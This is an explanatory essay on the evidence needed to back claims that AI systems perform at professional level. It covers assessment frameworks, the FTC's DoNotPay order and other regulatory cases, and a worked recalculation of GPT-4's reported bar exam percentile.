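# What Evidence Should Back a Claim That an AI System Performs at Professional Level

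## What "professional level" means and what is offered as proof

A professional-level claim is a statement that an AI system does a defined professional task as well as qualified people do. Companies, researchers and officials now often make such claims about very different achievements. In June 2025 Microsoft announced, in King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), that its diagnostic system had solved 85.5% of a set of hard medical cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* presented a model "matching or exceeding industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons" on knowledge work from 44 occupations. In June 2026 Garfield, a British law firm that Borman's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* (2026) describes as "AI-only", won at trial against an opponent with ordinary lawyers. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law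 firm just won a court case* (2026) reported the win as a claimed world first.

These achievements have little in common beyond the comparison with people. Microsoft counted correct diagnoses. OpenAI counted how often expert graders rated the model's work as good as or better than a professional's (the win-or-tie rate). Garfield won one lawsuit, in which the judge's job was to decide which side was right, however good the lawyers were. Someone who hears only that an AI "performs like a doctor" or "like a lawyer" can't tell what kind of result the claim rests on, and a hospital or law firm needs to know that before it decides what to let the system do. Sellers also have reason to care, because the US Federal Trade Commission took action over a "robot lawyer" that, the agency said, nobody had tested against human lawyers.

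### How people come to count as professionals

Patients rarely ask a surgeon for evidence of skill, because institutions have already collected it. A future doctor or lawyer usually spends years on a degree, passes a licensing exam and works for a time under licensed practitioners. After that, a professional body can suspend those who fall short of its standards, and clients can sue. The details vary a lot by country and profession. Most American states, for instance, don't require new lawyers to complete a period of supervised practice.

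The checks catch different failures. An exam is a cheap way to find gaps in knowledge, and it tests thousands of candidates in the same way. It is bad at finding the trainee who knows the textbook but never calls the patient back, or the lawyer who drafts well but misses the filing date. Supervisors see these failures because they work with people for months. Discipline and liability come later, removing some people from practice and giving the rest a reason to be careful.

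This is why an exam can be narrow. Examiners assume that a candidate who passes can also do things they never tested, such as hold a conversation, remember last week's client, and notice when a question is beyond her. These assumptions are mostly safe for human candidates, and the other checks catch many of the exceptions. Nobody can take them for granted with an AI system. A model may state the rules of evidence perfectly and then invent a case to cite, a combination that would be very strange in a law graduate.

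AI systems have usually met only the exam requirement, with a few recent exceptions. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has approved Garfield, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). In Utah, a pilot programme lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, which closely resembles supervised practice. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic has also obtained malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, which serves at least part of the purpose of a human doctor's liability. But the permission is narrow. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI may not issue new prescriptions,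 handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. People still dispute whether an AI should practise medicine with no doctor checking it.

"Professional level" also depends on which professional the system is compared with. A pass mark sets a minimum. American courts in older malpractice cases also used a minimum, comparing a doctor with the minimum skill common among physicians in good standing rather than with the average physician. Microsoft's claim used an average over 21 people, while OpenAI's test compares the model's work with one professional's at a time. A system can meet the minimum and still be well below the average, so "as good as a doctor" must be much more specific before anyone can check it.

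### Miller's four levels

Medical educators faced a version of this problem long before AI. Their best-known answer is the pyramid that psychologist George Miller proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller's premise was that no single assessment method could cover the complexities of medical practice. His pyramid therefore has four levels, each needing its own methods. The examples below also apply it to law.

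| Level | What the tester looks at | In law | In medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Answers to exam questions | Picks the right deadline for an appeal from four options | Picks the drug that is dangerous alongside a given blood thinner |
| Knows how | A written answer to a written case | Reads a tenant's papers and advises whether to sue | Reads a case history and proposes a diagnosis and the next test |
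| Shows how | Performance in a simulation | Interviews an actor playing the tenant and draws out the letter the tenant forgot to mention | Questions an actor playing a patient with chest pain and explains the plan |
| Does | Results in ordinary work | Handles real tenants' claims, while the tester counts missed deadlines and money recovered | Sees real patients, while the tester counts missed heart attacks |

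The most important distinction is between the last row and the rows above it. Norcini (2003) explains in *Work based assessment* that "does" refers to what happens in practice. Multiple-choice papers, simulations and staged clinical exams all belong to the lower levels because the situation is artificial.

Four kinds of evidence are often used to support claims that an AI performs at professional level. Licensing exams mostly test what a system knows, though their essay questions and written cases also test "knows how". In a blinded comparison, experts grade finished work from a model and from a professional without knowing who produced which. The work can be long and realistic, but somebody has already defined the task and gathered the files, so the comparison still mostly tests "knows how" and only partly tests the level above.

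Tests with real users check whether ordinary people get the right answer when they use the system, often on an invented problem. They are simulations, so they belong to "shows how". They can expose a failure that a written test can't, in which the system has the right knowledge but the user comes away with the wrong idea after leaving out a symptom or misreading the reply. Field trials, which are usually randomised, are the only kind of test that reaches "does", because they follow the system into real work and measure what happens to that work or to the people it serves.

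Some evidence falls between levels. Microsoft's system had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, which is much closer to a consultation than a multiple-choice paper is. But the patient was a published case record, so the system didn't have to deal with someone who might panic, forget things or get worse while waiting. King and Nori themselves call for evidence from real clinical environments before any broad roll-out. Garfield's win belongs at the top level because the case and the opponent were real, but nobody can tell from one case how much of the result was due to good lawyering and how much to the strength of the claim.

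Norcini calls the superiority of assessment in actual practice a "sensible but still unproved assumption", so the pyramid should not be read as proof that field evidence is better than every other kind. Most people want to know about patients' outcomes, but these are hard to interpret. Several people treat the same patient, so it is unclear who deserves the credit. Patients with the same condition differ in how ill they are, doctors see different mixes of conditions, and a reliable estimate requires many patients.

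All of this applies to AI. If researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, the differences between patients even out on average, but the trial still needs large numbers of patients. If staff work alongside the system, the trial measures their combined performance, which is a problem if the claim is about the AI alone.

Norcini also warns that doctors who choose the records for their own portfolios will naturally choose their best work. Product announcements have the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) prints enthusiastic accounts from early users next to the test scores. Those accounts come from real work, so in a sense they belong at the top of the pyramid, but the company picked them.

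A later review, *Assessment of Professional Competence* (2010), describes competence as specific to the kind of case, and calls this one of the best-documented findings in the field. Skill at one kind of case is a weak guide to skill at another, so good contract review gives only limited support to a claim about litigation. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) extends the pyramid to the decision to entrust a trainee with work, which is close to the decision a hospital faces over an AI system. Another proposal adds a fifth level, "Is", for doctors who have made the profession's values part of their identity, but a claim about a defined task doesn't cover that level.

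### Terms for judging a test

*Validity* is how far a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. The same bar exam score may be good evidence that a model knows contract law but poor evidence that it can run a trial. King and Nori question the validity of medical exams, arguing that multiple-choice questions favour memorisation and overstate the competence of AI systems.

Doctronic gave Utah a comparison of its AI's treatment plans with those of physicians in 500 urgent care cases, which showed a 99.2% match. Medical Economics reports that officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead with the pilot. However, the pilot is about renewing prescriptions for long-term conditions. The figure is reassuring if urgent care is the harder task, as it may well be, but someone still has to argue that the results apply to renewals.

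Another limitation of the 99.2% figure is that it measures agreement with physicians rather than agreement with *ground truth*, which is what was in fact the case, established independently of the AI and the people in the comparison. If the physicians and the AI overlooked the same thing, that counts as a match, and if the AI was right where the physicians were wrong, that counts against the AI. Microsoft had a better basis for comparison because every case in its set came with a final diagnosis published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

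Much professional work has no answer key. No later event settles whether a strategy memo was good, for example, so testers rely on expert judgement. The comparison then needs *blinding*, which means the graders do not know whether a person or an AI produced the work. Graders who do know may mark the AI down out of suspicion, or up because it impresses them. Blinding prevents this only if the work doesn't reveal its author, and a familiar tone or layout can be enough to reveal it. Blinding also doesn't help when a grader is too rushed to spot a wrong figure.

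The *comparator* is the people against whom a tester measures the AI, and the conditions they work under. Those conditions can matter a great deal. Microsoft's physicians in 2025 had no access to colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, which King and Nori defend as a fair comparison with raw human performance. The research published in the journal *Science* in October 2026 included a second group of doctors, who could use textbooks and web search. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, gives 83% for the AI, 22% for doctors without reference material and 36% for the second group. The AI was therefore nearly four times as accurate as the first group, but a little over twice as accurate as the second, which was the fairer comparison. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with "more than twice". 박 also relays an objection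 from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would take on cases this hard.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it, because models learn from enormous amounts of text, which can easily include old exam questions, model answers and journal cases. A high score on such material may reflect skill or memory, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The simplest protection is to use unpublished questions or questions written after the model's training data ends.

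### Where AI stands in late 2026

It is hardly worth asking any more whether a leading model can pass a licensing exam. In 2023 it was news that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, though other researchers later disputed its reported percentile. By mid-2025, according to King and Nori, generative AI was getting near-perfect scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Scores on tests of finished work have risen quickly too. On GDPval, the test behind OpenAI's claim about 44 occupations, the win-or-tie rate went from 70.9% for GPT‑5.2 to 83.0% for GPT‑5.4 and 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, which came out in April 2026. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and advertised the model for "the most demanding professional work".

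Results vary much more on long, realistic tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which the best model scored 75.5% as of September 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) collects specialist tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, on which the best model scored 12%. Neither score settles a professional-level claim by itself, because neither compares models with people. Without scores from working bankers and lawyers on the same tasks, under stated conditions, 12% could be above what a good specialist would score or far below it.

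## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A missing comparator is the most obvious gap in a professional-level claim, but there are usually others. No test could disprove the claim "our AI drafts contracts like a lawyer", because the seller can always dismiss bad results by saying the testers chose odd contracts, hired unusually good lawyers or used last year's software. To make the claim testable, the seller has to state eight things before the test: the task, the range of cases, the comparator and its tools, the setting, the role people play, the outcome, the accepted shortfall and the model version.

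### What goes wrong when something is missing

"Drafting" might mean filling in a template, or it might also mean working out from a client's muddled phone call that she needs a licence rather than a sale. If the seller has tested only template-filling and the customer expects both, they are using the same word for different tasks.

A claim can also be unclear about which cases it covers. Most non-disclosure agreements look alike, while a custody agreement depends on the family, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Likewise, Doctronic's urgent care results are weak evidence about its performance on prescription renewals.

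If the comparison group is vaguely defined, the tester can make the comparison too easy for the AI, perhaps without meaning to. Microsoft's first group of doctors, for instance, had no textbooks or web search. Few lawyers draft from a blank page, so a tester who takes away their templates isn't measuring how well they normally work. Experience also matters, because "a lawyer" could be a new graduate or a partner with thirty years in shipping law.

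The setting is probably the easiest element to overlook. Test instructions are often tidy because a lawyer has already gone through the client's emails. A system that does well on these instructions may still fail a customer who forgets to mention that she has promised the same rights to someone else.

The claim should also specify what part people play in producing the results. Excellent results for drafts that a lawyer has corrected may be little evidence of the quality of a draft that a customer downloads directly.

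If a claim doesn't state an outcome, the seller can report whichever results are favourable, and satisfaction scores often are. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, has criticised AI productivity claims that rest on users' perceptions rather than measurable data. Clients are especially poor judges of contracts, because a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute breaks out years later.

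A seller who claims that an AI system performs "as well as a lawyer" has to name the largest shortfall that would not matter (the non-inferiority margin), because no test of finite size could show that the two perform exactly equally well. The right margin depends on the stakes. The seller has to choose it before seeing the results, because afterward they could call any gap trivial.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. Scores on GDPval have risen so fast that a test of an older model can badly understate what a newer one can do. Updates usually improve average performance, but they can still cause failures on a particular task. This risk is greater for companies that build on someone else's model, because the supplier may change it without asking them. The prompts, tools and document library used with the model can affect results as much as the model itself.

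### The contract claim with every element filled in

Here is how a seller might complete the claim. The values are only an illustration, and another seller could reasonably choose different ones.

| Element | What the seller states |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a complete first draft of a services agreement from the client's own account of the deal |
| Range of cases | Deals worth up to $250,000, under New York law, for businesses with fewer than 50 employees |
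| Comparator and tools | New York lawyers with three to ten years of commercial practice, using their usual templates and legal databases, with up to three hours per draft |
| Setting | Clients with a real deal under way, who brief the system and a lawyer separately and in their own words |
| Part people play | Clients answer follow-up questions; no lawyer sees the system's draft before grading |
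| Outcome | Share of drafts with a serious error, meaning an unenforceable term, a term that contradicts the client's instructions, or a missing protection that the client asked for; two senior lawyers grade the drafts blind |
| Accepted shortfall | Two percentage points |
| Model version | Release 3.2, with the same model, prompts and template library throughout the test |

A testable version of the claim is: "Release 3.2 drafts services agreements for small New York businesses without a lawyer's review, and its rate of serious errors is at most two percentage points above that of experienced commercial lawyers using their normal tools." If the lawyers make serious errors in 6% of drafts, the claim holds only if the system makes them in no more than 8%. If a large test finds that the system's rate is 15%, the claim is wrong.

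The full claim is too long for a slogan, so the seller can print a shorter one, such as "drafts services agreements as reliably as an experienced lawyer", if the full terms are easy to find and the short version doesn't suggest a wider range of work. "Drafts contracts like a lawyer" suggests a wider range, because customers will reasonably think it includes leases and prenuptial agreements.

### Doing something once and doing it dependably

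A claim about a single event, such as "Our system has done X," needs much less evidence than this, because verifying that event settles it. For example, in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

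We can accept that the model's proof is correct without knowing what a mathematician could have done in the same time. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer program can check every step, so we don't have to rely on expert readers to notice mistakes.

A correct proof contains no information about an error rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, because the proof shows neither number. Suppose a model solves problems of a certain difficulty with probability *p* on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1% and *k* is 300, that chance is about 95%. So after 300 tries, a developer will very probably have a success to announce whether the model fails 99 times in 100 or hardly ever. Knowing that there was only one try wouldn't help much either, since a model that succeeds only 5% of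 the time can still succeed on its first try.

A high failure rate may be tolerable in mathematics, because researchers can discard 299 bad attempts and keep the good one, provided they can tell which it is. The client of a contract-drafting service gets one draft and usually can't tell whether it is good. She needs to know how often the system gets it wrong, which requires counting every attempt on cases that the seller didn't pick. The test should also allow only as many drafts as customers get.

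Product demonstrations often blur this distinction. Fleischaker lists demonstrations that imply a level of performance the AI "cannot consistently deliver" among the advertising body's recurring complaints. In such a demonstration, the system may really have done what the video shows.

### The "robot lawyer" case

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised lawyer-like performance with almost none of the eight elements. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months and promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", able to sue anyone at the press of a button. DoNotPay promised "ironclad" demand letters and "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time", and offered to draft non-disclosure agreements, leases, prenuptial agreements and custody agreements suited to the customer's needs. The *Complaint* also alleges that its website displayed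 a quotation comparing the robot favourably with human lawyers, which appeared to come from the *Los Angeles Times* but was written by a high-school student in an opinion piece for a part of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

The product did much less than this. According to the FTC, an assault victim who chose the "Sue Now" feature had to supply only a short phrase describing the incident. At the end, the chatbot asked for any further questions or concerns, then gave the same irrelevant reply about updating personal details no matter what the victim typed. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it did not.

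DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. The agency alleged that, for most of these features, employees hadn't tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice at all, and the company hadn't hired lawyers to do so. Subscribers complained that the service failed to ask for relevant facts and produced documents unfit for use.

The California State Bar had been investigating DoNotPay since November 2021. In January 2022, the company's chief executive promised the State Bar that DoNotPay would drop the "robot lawyer" description. The FTC found that the phrase was still in the company's app store listings in November 2023.

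The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay in September 2024 and reported that its commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to make the settlement final. The settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

### What the order requires as evidence

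The FTC's *Decision and Order* covers far more than law. It defines professional services as activities that people have traditionally performed and that require either advanced knowledge, usually gained through long specialised study, or "invention, imagination, originality, or talent" in a recognised artistic or creative field. The examples include medicine, accounting, translation, teaching, advertising and photography. The definition doesn't depend on a licence, so the order would also apply if DoNotPay launched an automated bookkeeping service.

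Before DoNotPay claims that a product performs such a service like a professional, it must hold "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. The evidence must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, and it has to pass a two-part test:

1. Qualified people have conducted and evaluated the work objectively.
2. The profession generally accepts work of that kind as yielding accurate and reliable results.

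The evidence must also be sufficient by the standards of the field and in light of all the other relevant evidence. DoNotPay must have it when it makes the claim. For five years after it last uses a claim, it must keep any tests, studies or complaints in its possession that cast doubt on that claim. This duty is valuable because a company that runs ten tests and publishes the best one still has to keep the other nine, which the agency can demand.

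The first part of the test is fairly easy to apply. By the FTC's account, DoNotPay would have failed it because no lawyer had evaluated its output. The second part is harder because it isn't obvious which methods of testing software against lawyers are ones that lawyers generally accept as reliable. They accept the bar exam for people, but alongside other checks that software mostly doesn't undergo. It would be hard to substantiate "like a lawyer" without comparing the product with lawyers, but the order specifies no method, comparator or margin, so DoNotPay would have to work out the comparison for itself.

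The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to go further and require audits before release and throughout the product's life. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, reasoning that the evidence requirement already dealt with the deception. DoNotPay may therefore sell an untested legal product as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about what the product can do.

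The order is also a weaker precedent than it may look. It is a consent order, a settlement in which DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges, and no court weighed the evidence. It binds DoNotPay, its successors and the people acting with it, normally for 20 years. Other companies are subject only to the general federal ban on deceptive practices, though they can learn from the order how the agency is likely to read that ban.

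### Other law on claims about AI professionals

Texas reached a settlement in 2024 over a claim that seemed much more precise. Pieces Technologies sold software that drafts clinical summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (roughly, how often the software makes serious false or misleading statements) of less than 1 per 100,000. The state considered the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Under the settlement, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them.

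Pieces objected that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products. In a statement quoted by Alder, the editor of The HIPAA Journal, the company also pointed out that no industry-wide system exists for classifying such errors by risk. That seems a fair defence against the charge of breaking a common standard, but it also explains why a buyer couldn't interpret the number. Someone had to decide what "severe" meant and what the 100,000 counted. If it counted summaries, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to support the figure at 95% confidence. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but that total doesn't show how many were checked.

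The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates titles rather than performance. It extends the state's existing rules on health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. They may not use terms in the system's advertising or functions that falsely imply a health care licence, or that imply a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek injunctions. A company that avoids such terms can comply with this law without having tested its system. A company that had proved its chatbot diagnoses better than most doctors would still break the law by having it pose as one.

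The FTC has become warier of regulating AI itself, but not of policing claims about it. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews, because it decided that the company had broken no law. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* still cited DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement the agency "will continue to do" against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Ferguson (2024), then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, supported the DoNotPay case in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* as ordinary enforcement of honest business conduct. He doubted, however, that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a system really could give accurate legal advice. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reports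 that Ferguson again told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would pursue deceptive AI claims but shouldn't become an all-purpose AI regulator.

In July 2026 the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The proposal concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological or other undisclosed aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that errors due to the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concern. The DoNotPay order is a better guide to how much evidence a company needs to claim its system performs "like a lawyer".

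The same demand for evidence applies to vendors that sell only to other businesses, even when the buyers are sophisticated. The agency brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025, and Fleischaker writes that many of the most recent ones involve claims made to businesses.

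## Checking a bar exam score and its percentile

A claim with an exact number can still mislead if the number depends on an unsuitable comparison group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers", and journalists and legal scholars widely repeated the figure. GPT-4 very probably passed, and its score of about 298 out of 400 is plausible, although half of it depends on informal grading. But that score is in the top 10% only when compared with a group made up largely of people who had already failed the exam.

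### The exam and the score

The Uniform Bar Exam is a 12-hour, two-day licensing exam shared by many American states. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions for 200 points, write six essays for 120 points and complete two longer tasks for 80. In each longer task, they draft a document such as a legal memo using only the facts and legal sources supplied. The written and multiple-choice halves count equally, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on the other. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 out of 400, and 270 is the most common.

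*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test was run and reports a total of 297 for GPT-4, with 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the longer tasks. OpenAI's total of 298 includes one more point for multiple choice. ChatGPT, an earlier model, scored 213, a clear fail.

For the multiple-choice half, "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" used a full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the real one. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% over repeated runs, while human candidates average about 68%. For the written half, the paper used the questions from July 2022, and two of the paper's authors gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.2 out of 6.

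GPT-4's written marks seem to have been converted into points in direct proportion, since 4.2 is 70% of 6, and 84 and 56 are 70% of 120 and 80. Real examiners scale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. The number of points given for a 4.2 in a real sitting therefore depends on how everyone else did, and the official method could have raised or lowered GPT-4's total.

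### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's technical report explained how the company calculated GPT-4's percentiles for other exams, but gave no source for its bar exam percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who wrote that GPT-4's combined score was "approaching the 90th percentile" according to a chart from a recent exam.

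The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles. Illinois published them for its own, similar bar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, and Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies that sitting as the benchmark the original researchers cited.

February is a bad month to choose for a percentile comparison because most of the people who sit the exam then have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were resitting and 284 were taking the exam for the first time. In February 2023, only 35% of resitters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

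The NCBE uses a statistical procedure called equating to keep the meaning of a score the same from one sitting to the next, so differences in exam difficulty do not explain the gap between the February and July percentiles. A 298 represents the same performance in either month, and its percentile changes only because the other candidates do. On the July chart that Martínez used, a 298 falls at about the 68th percentile.

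February test-takers still score lower on average than July test-takers. The national average on the multiple-choice half was 131.2 in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Multistate Bar Examination mean score inches up for February exam*, and 140.7 in July, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*. Using a February chart today would still make a middling score look better than it is.

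The percentile also changed as people repeated it. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, reported that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", which put it in the 90th percentile. But 75% was its accuracy on the multiple-choice half, and the percentile was for the whole exam. *Uniform Bar Exam*, a page on the model-ranking site LLM Stats, lists GPT-4 as the leader with a score of 90.0%, which would be 360 points on the 400-point exam.

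### Recalculating the percentile

Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple-choice half | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

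The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile among those who passed, but its results and main table give the 45th. The 45th is the better figure because the method yields it for a score of 298. Another table gives the 48th for a score of 300.

No chart exists for first-timers alone, so Martínez assumed their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which requires only an average and a standard deviation. The first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the average total should be about twice 143.8, or 287.6. Martínez estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate and pass mark.

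A reader can check the result with a calculator. According to Martínez's table, 31% of first-timers score below 270. On a normal curve, 31% of people fall below the point that is 0.496 standard deviations under the average. So:

- The standard deviation is (287.6 − 270) / 0.496, or about 35.5 points.
- GPT-4's score is (298 − 287.6) / 35.5, or about 0.29 standard deviations above the average. About 62% of a normal curve lies below that point.
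- To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, remove the 31% who scored under 270. That leaves 69 of every 100 first-timers, of whom 62 − 31 = 31 scored below GPT-4. And 31 / 69 is about 45%.

The last step works for any exam with a pass mark. If a score is at percentile *P* among all test-takers and *F*% of test-takers failed, its percentile among those who passed is 100 × (*P* − *F*) / (100 − *F*).

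The standard deviation is the least certain input, since it combines one state's pass rate with a national average, but the percentiles don't depend on it much. If it were 30 points, GPT-4 would be at about the 64th percentile of first-timers and the 49th of those who passed. If it were 40, the figures would be about the 60th and the 41st. On Martínez's estimate, the top 10% of first-timers would start at about 333, 35 points more than GPT-4 got.

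The 15th percentile for written work is less certain. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, on the assumption that they had all failed the exam. Some of them will have passed because they did well on the multiple-choice half. They wrote worse answers than GPT-4, so excluding them lowers GPT-4's percentile. Martínez admits that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out on average. GPT-4's true percentile on the written half is probably a few points above the 15th, but still low.

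### Which group to use

Martínez recommended first-time test takers as the most accurate comparison group, or those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, in a talk quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. Using first-time takers avoids counting people again each time they resit, while limiting the group to those who passed removes people who may never practise.

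Even those who passed are only a rough stand-in for lawyers. They took the exam after months of revision, and a lawyer who has spent ten years on tax disputes might do badly on a surprise question about criminal procedure. Candidates also have little reason to aim much above the pass mark, because a higher score brings no extra right to practise. As Martínez points out, this makes a high percentile less meaningful than on an admissions test, where every point can help. States only need to know whether a candidate passed, and GPT-4's pass is also the most defensible part of the claim about its performance.

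### How reliable the written score is

All these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Trusting that score is reasonable for the multiple-choice half, which has an answer key. The written half needs graders, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't replicate the official process.

Official graders work from detailed guidance on which issues an answer to each question should raise and how to assign marks. Katz and colleagues report no such rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes from candidates who passed. Maryland doesn't disclose those answers' marks, and it describes them as neither average nor necessarily perfect, so an answer that looks about as good as one of them could deserve quite a range of marks.

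The graders, a law professor and a licensed attorney, clearly knew the law, but they don't report any training in grading this exam. Official graders first mark 30 practice essays blind and check that they give the same mark to work of the same quality. The two authors knew whose answers they were reading and agreed on each mark together. They later sent samples, blinded according to Martínez, to other lawyers, whose assessments matched or exceeded their own. This is some reassurance against favouritism, but the other lawyers saw only selected samples and presumably had no rubric either.

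GPT-4 also worked under different conditions from human candidates. Katz and colleagues gave it the parts of each question one at a time, lightly reworded into full sentences, because they had found that this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates get all the parts at once and must divide 30 minutes among them.

This matters because even experts disagree a lot when grading legal essays. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on grading written law answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula predicts this gain. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent graders has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For two independent graders, that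 is about 0.73. Two people who settle on a mark together are not independent, so their mark may be less reliable than that.

Small changes in marks have large effects on the percentile. Martínez considers a GPT-4 score 9 points lower on the written half, a loss of only about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale. Its written work would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th, and its total would drop to 289, about the 52nd percentile of first-timers and the 30th of those who passed.

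The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed only 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270. That requires an average mark of about 3.4, so GPT-4 would have fallen short only if the graders had been too generous by an average of 0.8 of a mark. Martínez agrees that the written scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the claim.

### What the replication found

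Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half. Katz and colleagues had tried two prompts at three settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and run each combination three times. Martínez added two more temperatures and ran each combination five times, for a total of 50 runs. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original. Neither temperature nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference.

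But both of those prompts were quite helpful, since they identified the task as the bar exam and specified the answer format. When Martínez only asked GPT-4 to answer the question, its accuracy fell to 70.9%. With the best settings and some worked examples, it rose to 79.5%. The scaled scores were about 150 and 164, which are the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam among people who passed. The same model could therefore look like a typical successful candidate or an excellent one, so a percentile for GPT-4 applies only to the test setup that produced it.

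Martínez still finds a large improvement between successive models. Compared with first-time test takers, GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. That gain was arguably a better reason for lawyers to pay attention in 2023 than the reported 90th percentile score.

### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the critique, telling Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which, according to anecdotal evidence, set law students back.

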